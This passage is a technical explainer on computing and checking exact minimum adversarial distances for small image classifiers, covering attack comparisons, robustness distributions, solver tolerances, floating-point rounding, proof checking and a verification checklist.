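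Combining different attacks works better. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) compared a pool of seven attacks with MIPVerify on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They trained nine networks per dataset, using three designs and three training methods, and measured untargeted l∞ distances. For each image, they kept the nearest adversarial example found by any attack and capped MIPVerify's search at that distance multiplied by a small safety factor.

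The pool's mean distance was 4.1% above the exact one on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. Individual attacks did much worse:

| Attack | Mean excess, MNIST | Mean excess, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| One gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| All seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No single attack was best on both datasets, and an attack with a poor average could still be useful. The Brendel–Bethge attack was among the weaker ones on MNIST, but removing it from the pool raised the excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack did. Extra computation mattered less than using a variety of attacks, since a faster setting of the same attacks gave an excess of 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.

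These results are errors in distance, while the finding that PGD missed 43% of vulnerable images is a count at a given radius, so the two can both be true. At radius 0.1, an attack that overshoots by 4% would miss only the images whose ε* lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. If many images fall in that range, a small error in distance produces a large error in the count. Tjeng and colleagues also used PGD alone, at larger radii and on networks trained for certification. When no exact solver is feasible, the attack distance for each image is more informative than a count of successes at one radius.

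### Predicting the exact distance from an attack

An attack that always overshot the exact distance by 10% would be as good as an exact solver for many purposes, since one could correct for the error. Marro and Lombardi therefore checked how well a straight line relates the pool's distance to the exact one. The average R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

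They also fitted lines meant to lie above the exact distance for only 1% of images. On images left out of the fitting, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.3% for nearly every network, though it reached 4.1% for one CIFAR-10 network with the faster attack setting. Each line gives a statistical lower estimate of ε*, not a certified radius. Fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, so the method cannot replace the solver, but it could extend results from a few hundred solved images to the rest of a dataset.

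Timeouts make these figures less reliable. The solver had up to two hours per image, and Marro and Lombardi excluded the images for which it had not proved the minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 network, only 56% of the images remained. The attacks may do worse on the excluded images, but this can't be checked without exact distances. The networks were also small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 56%. Even so, the study took about 45,000 core-hours.

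Marro and Lombardi also propose using the distance as a defence. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on every input the classifier receives and flags the input if another class lies within ε. Suppose someone alters x by at most ε to get a misclassified input x′. The original x is then within ε of x′ and has a different class, so an exact attack on x′ will always find an input of another class within ε, and the method will flag x′. However, the method requires an exact search for every input and also flags unaltered inputs that lie near a boundary. If an ordinary attack replaces the exact one, every flagged input still has another class within ε, but some altered inputs go unflagged.

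### Testing whether a defence works

When a defence makes an attack fail, the adversarial examples may be farther away or only harder to find. Exact distances can distinguish the two cases. Carlini and colleagues used them to test adversarial training with PGD, which had no proof that it improved robustness. In the 35 searches that finished for both the undefended and the adversarially trained network, the mean l∞ distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also calls this a 423% improvement, but the increase is 323%.) The distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack exceeded the exact minimum by about the same percentage on both networks, so there was no sign that the defence worked only against the attack used in training.

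The factor of 4.2 is probably too high for typical inputs, because the searches that finished on the ordinary network were mostly those with a nearby adversarial example. Over all 90 searches, using the best upper bound where Reluplex timed out, the mean distance rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. Adversarial training reduced the distance in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%. A test on a handful of images could easily miss or exaggerate these reductions.

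Researchers can also use exact distances to test design choices unrelated to adversarial training. In *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) trained small networks on only 50 or 100 of the 784 pixels, selected with a mixed-integer program. They hypothesised that using fewer inputs would give an attacker fewer pixels to manipulate. They then computed the exact l∞ distance to a randomly chosen wrong class for 100 test images per dataset.

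The mean distance rose in every comparison. For a Fashion-MNIST network with two layers of 40 neurons, it rose from 0.084 with all the pixels to 0.129 with 50, an increase of 54%. Zhao and colleagues report an average increase of 89% for the same network because they calculate the percentage for each image before averaging, which gives more weight to images that started with a small distance. However, accuracy fell considerably, from 87.5% to about 80%.

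### Distances across a whole dataset

A mean can hide large differences between images, and adversarial accuracy depends on the chosen radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead studied the full distribution of certified radii for a network. They used 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, and the first 100 training and first 100 test images. After excluding misclassified images, they had 2,301 network-image pairs.

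For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 for the largest one that a complete verifier could prove safe. The search runs two queries at a time, at the points that divide the remaining range into thirds. If the first answer also settles the other query, the program cancels that query. Compared with ordinary binary search, this reduced the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used 25% more processor time. Each query had a one-hour limit, and unanswered queries left the remaining range wider than the grid spacing in only 61 of the 2,301 cases.

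The distributions show that the ranking of networks by robustness can depend on the radius tested. At 0.012, a common choice in verification work, one network was safe on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first network was safe on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so most images have fairly small radii and a few have much larger ones. Bosman and colleagues suggest that a modest sample could therefore be enough to describe a network's robustness on unseen images. They also found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images.

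The evidence for the log-normal shape is limited. It comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the proposed one, and can miss moderate differences with only about 100 images. When Bosman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 400 other images on five of the networks, the test no longer supported the log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values, but a larger sample could also produce this result if the distribution were only approximately log-normal. Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit the log-normal shape either.

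An image that is fragile for one network may not be fragile for another, so a list of "hard" images from one network is a poor guide to the next. On test images, the rank correlation between two networks' radii averaged 0.39 and was as low as 0.13 for one pair.

Bosman and colleagues also retrained the network with the highest median radius, using either a one-step attack or PGD. These are the results for the 100 test images:

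| Training | Test accuracy | Images classified correctly | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.1% | 93 | 0.073 |
| one-step attack | 97.8% | 100 | 0.223 |
| PGD | 78.2% | 77 | 0.290 |

PGD training has the largest mean radius when the mean excludes the 23 images its network misclassified. If each misclassified image counts as a distance of zero, both kinds of adversarial training have a mean of 0.223. A mean distance is therefore hard to interpret without the network's accuracy.

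Adversarial training generally made verification slower in these experiments, but Reluplex had finished more searches on Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The effect seems to depend on the network and the verifier.

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign photographs, the brackets were often too wide to be useful. Bosman and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on both, allowing an hour per query and using radii spaced 1/255 apart. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, the verifier answered no queries for 62% of the test images. For a convolutional GTSRB network trained with PGD, every image had at least one unanswered query inside its bracket, and the average bracket was 0.048 wide, or about 12 steps of 1/255.

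## How a computed minimum can be wrong, and how to check it

A reported ε* depends on an adversarial example at that distance and a proof that no nearer one exists. Anyone can check the example by running the network on it, but the proof is harder to check, so errors in it are easier to miss. The most common mistakes happen earlier, when the user sets up the problem.

### The solver answered a different question

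Many classifiers rescale their inputs before the first layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. For MNIST the usual standard deviation is about 0.308, so a distance of 0.1 in rescaled units is only 0.031 in pixel units. Colour images often have a different standard deviation for each channel, so a single l∞ radius in rescaled units corresponds to three different pixel radii. When the two units are confused, the verifier's distances typically all differ from an attack's by roughly the same factor. A user can check for this by running the original image through both the verifier's copy of the network and the deployed one, comparing the scores, and recomputing the distance from the saved images. Building the rescaling into the network as an extra linear layer avoids the problem, since every distance is then in pixel units.

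Leaving out the pixel limits can make the computed distance too small. Suppose x1 in the running example could not exceed 1. The point (1.5, 0) would be invalid, and a nearest adversarial example would be (1, 2), at distance 2. A solver without the limit would still return 1.5. The error shows up as pixel values below 0 or above 1 in the returned image. Image software may clip these values when it saves the file, so it is safer to check them before saving.

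If someone reads the result of a targeted search as the untargeted minimum, nothing in the output will reveal the mistake. An adversarial example in a class that the query left out may be nearer. To check, one can list the classes that the query covered and run attacks targeting the remaining incorrect classes.

Ties can make a correct result look wrong. At (1.5, 0) the margin is exactly zero, and many programs break ties by choosing the class listed first, which may be the correct one. Tjeng and colleagues call a network robust if the correct score exceeds every other, but their condition for an adversarial example requires a rival score that is strictly higher, so a tie meets neither condition. If the returned input keeps its original class, the user can require the rival score to lead by a small amount. In the running example, requiring a lead of 0.01 increases the distance from 1.5 to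 1.505.

Another useful check is whether the network classifies the original image correctly. If it doesn't, the distance is 0 and there is nothing to search for.

### The search stopped early

A search that runs out of time leaves only a bracket. If U is the distance to the nearest example found and L is the proved lower bound, the relative optimality gap is

(U − L) / U.

After 40 seconds of the MIPVerify tutorial run described earlier, U was 0.0461 and L was 0.0324, a gap of 30%. A solver stops when the gap falls below a preset tolerance, often 0.01%, and reports the result as "optimal", so readers need to know the tolerance to interpret that label. A full report gives L, U, the tolerance, the time limit and the reason the solver stopped.

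For l2 distances, the solver usually minimises the squared distance, so the gap it reports is for the squared distance. A reported gap of 19% means that L² is 81% of U², so L is 90% of U and the gap in distance is 10%. When the solver minimises the margin at a fixed radius, the relative gap is not much use, because the margin may be close to zero. The result depends instead on whether the lower bound on the margin is positive.

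Timeouts also distort averages. Suppose three images have exact distances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and a fourth times out with a bracket of 0.08 to 0.20. Dropping the fourth gives a mean of 0.05. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately, with each exact distance counted as both, shows that the true mean is between 0.0575 and 0.0875, so 0.05 is too low. The median is 0.055 wherever the fourth distance lies in its bracket. When only a few images time out, the median is often the better number to report.

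### Solver tolerances

MILP solvers work with rounded numbers, so they accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small margin, typically up to about 10⁻⁶. They also accept an on/off variable that is within about 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. A large big-M constant multiplies these tolerances, so the resulting errors can be significant.

An M that is too large can also give a wrong answer. In the running example with M = 100,000 for every neuron, if the solver accepts δ = 0.99999 as 1, the constraint a ≤ z + M(1 − δ) allows the output to exceed z by 1. Both a1 and a2 can then be too high by 1, and the solver can report an adversarial example at (0.5, 0), although the true margin there is 2. This error is easy to catch by running the network on the returned input. With M = 6, which is enough for a search capped at radius 3, the same tolerance changes the distance by only 0.00006.

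An error that makes the reported distance too large is more serious. It can happen when rounding, or too small an M, makes the solver discard the branch that contains the nearest adversarial example. Running the returned example does not reveal the error, because that example is still adversarial, just not the nearest.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed how large such an error can be in a network designed to cause it. They modified Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network so that every test image had an adversarial example within 0.05. MIPVerify, using Gurobi, still reported an adversarial error of 4.38% at radius 0.1, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100%. On a small network made for the same purpose, the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all missed the adversarial examples in every setting tested.

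Zombori and colleagues also propose a check that takes little computation. The user changes every weight at random by about one part in a billion and verifies again. This did not alter the original network's accuracy or adversarial error, but on the modified network it exposed the hidden behaviour for 98.3% of the test images. About half of random changes disable the hidden behaviour instead of exposing it, so the user has to repeat the check or deploy the changed network. The researchers offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

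### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a perfect solver usually analyses a version of the network that computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format. Each operation rounds its result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, and the same network can produce slightly different scores on a CPU and a GPU.

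In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for inputs where this difference contradicts a proof. They dimmed 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images until MIPVerify could only just prove them safe, then searched for adversarial examples under five ways of computing the convolutions. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors. The incomplete verifier CROWN had certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify images so close to the boundary where rounding matters.

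A search for ε* ends at that boundary. Rounding shifts the distance by roughly the rounding error in the margin divided by the rate at which the lowest margin falls as the radius grows. In the running example the rate is 2, so an error of 0.000001 in the margin moves the distance by 0.0000005. For an ordinary network, rounding therefore tends to affect only the last digits of ε*, but it can still reverse a yes-or-no answer at a radius very close to ε*.

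Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives some idea of the scale. The study tested a certifier whose code had been formally proved correct and which computes in exact arithmetic. It derives an l2 certified radius from a limit on how fast the margin can change. False certificates did exist for ordinarily executed networks, but only at very small radii:

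| Precision of the deployed network | Radii at which Murray found false certificates |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no false certificates for unaltered test images on the three naturally trained networks. When Murray manipulated the weights, the search refuted 24 certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or up to 7.9% of those issued. The MNIST network's test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

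Murray also describes later attacks triggered by the environment where the network runs rather than by an input. The trigger can be the order of the network's additions, for example, or its numerical precision. A network attacked this way can behave well in the setting the verifier models and badly in the one where it is deployed. Better rounding inside the verifier doesn't help if the verifier models the wrong setting. The risk depends on who supplied the weights, and is remote for a network you trained yourself.

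### Running the returned example

The quickest check is to run the returned input through the deployed network on the same hardware and software. The upper end of the bracket is correct for that deployment if the class changes, the input is valid and the recomputed distance matches. This takes one forward pass but does not check the lower end.

The scores that a verifier prints are not a substitute for running the input through the network again. In VNN-COMP 2025, some tools omitted the network's outputs or reported different ones from ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running saved networks. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ignored the reported outputs and reran every input.

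If the class does not change, the input may produce a tie between classes or be the result of a tolerance. Moving it slightly farther from the original input often fixes this. In the running example, (1.501, 0) has a margin of −0.002, which gives an upper bound of 1.501. Saving an image with 256 levels per channel can change each pixel by up to 1/510, or about 0.002, so the saved image's class and distance also need checking.

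### Safety margins and outward rounding

One precaution is to verify at radius 0.1 but claim robustness only up to 0.09999. This barely weakens the claim and probably covers accidental rounding errors in an ordinary network. However, Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error may be larger than the margin.

A margin on the score can guarantee that a radius is safe for the deployed network. If rounding is proven never to change the margin by more than E anywhere in the region, it is enough for the lowest exact margin to be greater than E. With E = 0.001 in the running example, the condition is 3 − 2ε > 0.001, which holds for every radius below 1.4995. The hard part is proving the bound E for the whole region, not only at the original image.

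Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations can also make its bounds false. Outward rounding prevents this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimal places, 2/3 becomes 0.666 as a lower bound and 0.667 as an upper bound. Rounding to the nearest value would give 0.667 for both, and the lower bound would be false. PyRAT uses outward rounding. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

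Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding in both places. The table compares it with GPUPoly, an older GPU verifier that can also account for rounding. For each tool, the table gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies, first with exact arithmetic and then with 32-bit rounding included.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
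|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The comparison favors GPUPoly, which had a smaller region to certify and counted only part of the rounding. Murray's certifier took at most 16 milliseconds per image, but it gives a certified radius and cannot compute ε*. Including the rounding did not reduce the number of images either tool certified at 64 bits, but at 16 bits neither certified any. If a guarantee for the deployed network matters more than speed, running that network in 64-bit arithmetic is therefore a simple improvement.

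Exact methods that include rounding are still limited to small networks. Murray reports that FMIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that includes rounding, has results only for images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. General software verifiers can also be applied to the network's code, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that they do not scale well to large networks. Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If its weights and activations can take only widely spaced values, rounding after each step can remove the numerical error, so that the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly. This requires a network trained to use such values.

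### A second tool and tests with known answers

Comparing two tools' results can expose an error even when neither tool finishes. If one certifies radius 0.05 and the other returns a genuine adversarial example at 0.046, the certificate is false. A strong attack can provide the same test, so one is worth running inside every certified radius. Similarly, when tools' results conflict in VNN-COMP, the tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

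Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence, especially if both use the same solver or make the same assumption about arithmetic. In Zombori and colleagues' experiments, three different solvers gave the same wrong answer. The second tool should bound the network in a different way. It only has to verify that the network is robust at one radius just below the reported ε*, so it doesn't need to repeat the whole search.

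One can also test a verifier on problems with known answers. VNN-COMP 2025 included SoundnessBench, which is designed to expose verifiers that wrongly certify inputs with known counterexamples. Ordinary benchmarks are less suited to this because their proposers often remove the images on which an attack succeeds. A vision-transformer benchmark in the same competition may not reveal unsound verifiers for this reason, according to its proposers.

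Users can run a similar test on their own network by taking an adversarial example from an attack and running the verifier at a radius slightly larger than the example's distance from the original input. If the verifier returns "safe", it is wrong. The running example is also a good installation test, because a complete verifier should certify radius 1.4 and reject 1.6. Failing either test shows that the verifier gives wrong answers, but passing both does not prove that it is right about the next image.

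### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can also record the steps behind its result so that a much simpler program can check them. For a proof of safety, the record follows the branch-and-bound tree. The checker confirms that the tree's cases cover every possibility and that each final case contains a contradiction.

The contradictions are short. In the running example at radius 1.2, consider the case where z1 and z2 are both on. An adversarial example would have to satisfy

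3 − 2x1 + a3 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 1.2 and −a3 ≤ 0.

Multiplying these inequalities by 1, 2 and 1 and adding them cancels the variables and leaves 3 ≤ 2.4, which is false. The three multipliers are the whole proof for this case, and the checker only has to multiply and add. The other two cases of the earlier search also reduce to 3 ≤ 2.4. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

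*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this method for the verifier Marabou. If numerical error causes Marabou to wrongly report safety, the check should fail and warn the user. The main drawback is the size of the record, which grows with the number of cases. The record also needs a proof for each neuron bound that the verifier derives through a ReLU, and many of these bounds are unnecessary.

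Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove the unnecessary parts while the verifier runs. These are average results for one of their methods on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and on an MNIST network with seven layers of 250 ReLUs:

| | Collision avoidance, before | After | MNIST, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the proof | 302,021 | 52,890 | 49,202 | 8,820 |
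| Verification time | 266 s | 295 s | 1,278 s | 1,583 s |
| Checking time | 66 s | 8 s | 1,633 s | 266 s |

These averages cover only queries that every version solved. Of the 180 collision-avoidance queries, 57 ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes without the reduction, and 11 did with it. In one query, the proof check either failed or never ran because memory ran out, depending on the version. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability in Marabou, the kind of fault that proof checking should catch.

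The checker can have faults too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports a first checker formally proved correct. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) propose checking with exact fractions, so the result does not depend on the solver's tolerances.

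Checking a proof does not catch mistakes in how the user wrote the problem, such as wrong scaling, and the proof normally applies to a network computed without rounding. *TorchLean* (2026), which checks certificates in the proof assistant Lean, treats the connection between the proof and 32-bit or GPU execution as an explicit assumption.

Confirming a minimum distance requires a checked proof at only one radius, and that proof must cover all the rival classes. If a checker accepts the proof at 0.0460 and the deployed network misclassifies an example at 0.0461, the minimum lies between those radii, even if earlier steps of the search were wrong. Bisection can therefore use a fast tool that produces no proofs, followed by a slower, proof-producing tool at the largest radius found safe.

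### A checklist for a reported minimum distance

1. Find the norm, the units, the input limits and the rival classes. If any of them is missing, the number cannot be compared with another.
2. Run the original and the returned example through the deployed network. The class should be correct for the original and wrong for the example.
3. Recompute the distance from the saved files, after any rounding of pixel values.
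4. Ask for both ends of the bracket, the solver's gap tolerance and the reason it stopped. If there is no proved lower end, the number is only an attack's distance.
5. For a mixed-integer encoding, ask how the tool obtained its neuron bounds or M. An arbitrary large constant is a warning sign.
6. Run a strong attack inside the certified radius, against every class. One genuine success refutes the lower end.
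7. Ask whether the lower end allows for rounding in the verifier, in the deployed network, or in neither. For most current tools the answer is neither, which is usually tolerable for a network you trained yourself but not for one from an untrusted source.
8. If a decision depends on the result, confirm a radius just below it with a different kind of verifier or a checked proof.
9. For an average, count the inputs that timed out or that the network misclassified, and find out how the average treats them.
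10. Drop any digits that the gap or the rounding error makes meaningless. A bracket of 0.0324 to 0.0461 does not support a reported ε* of 0.0461.
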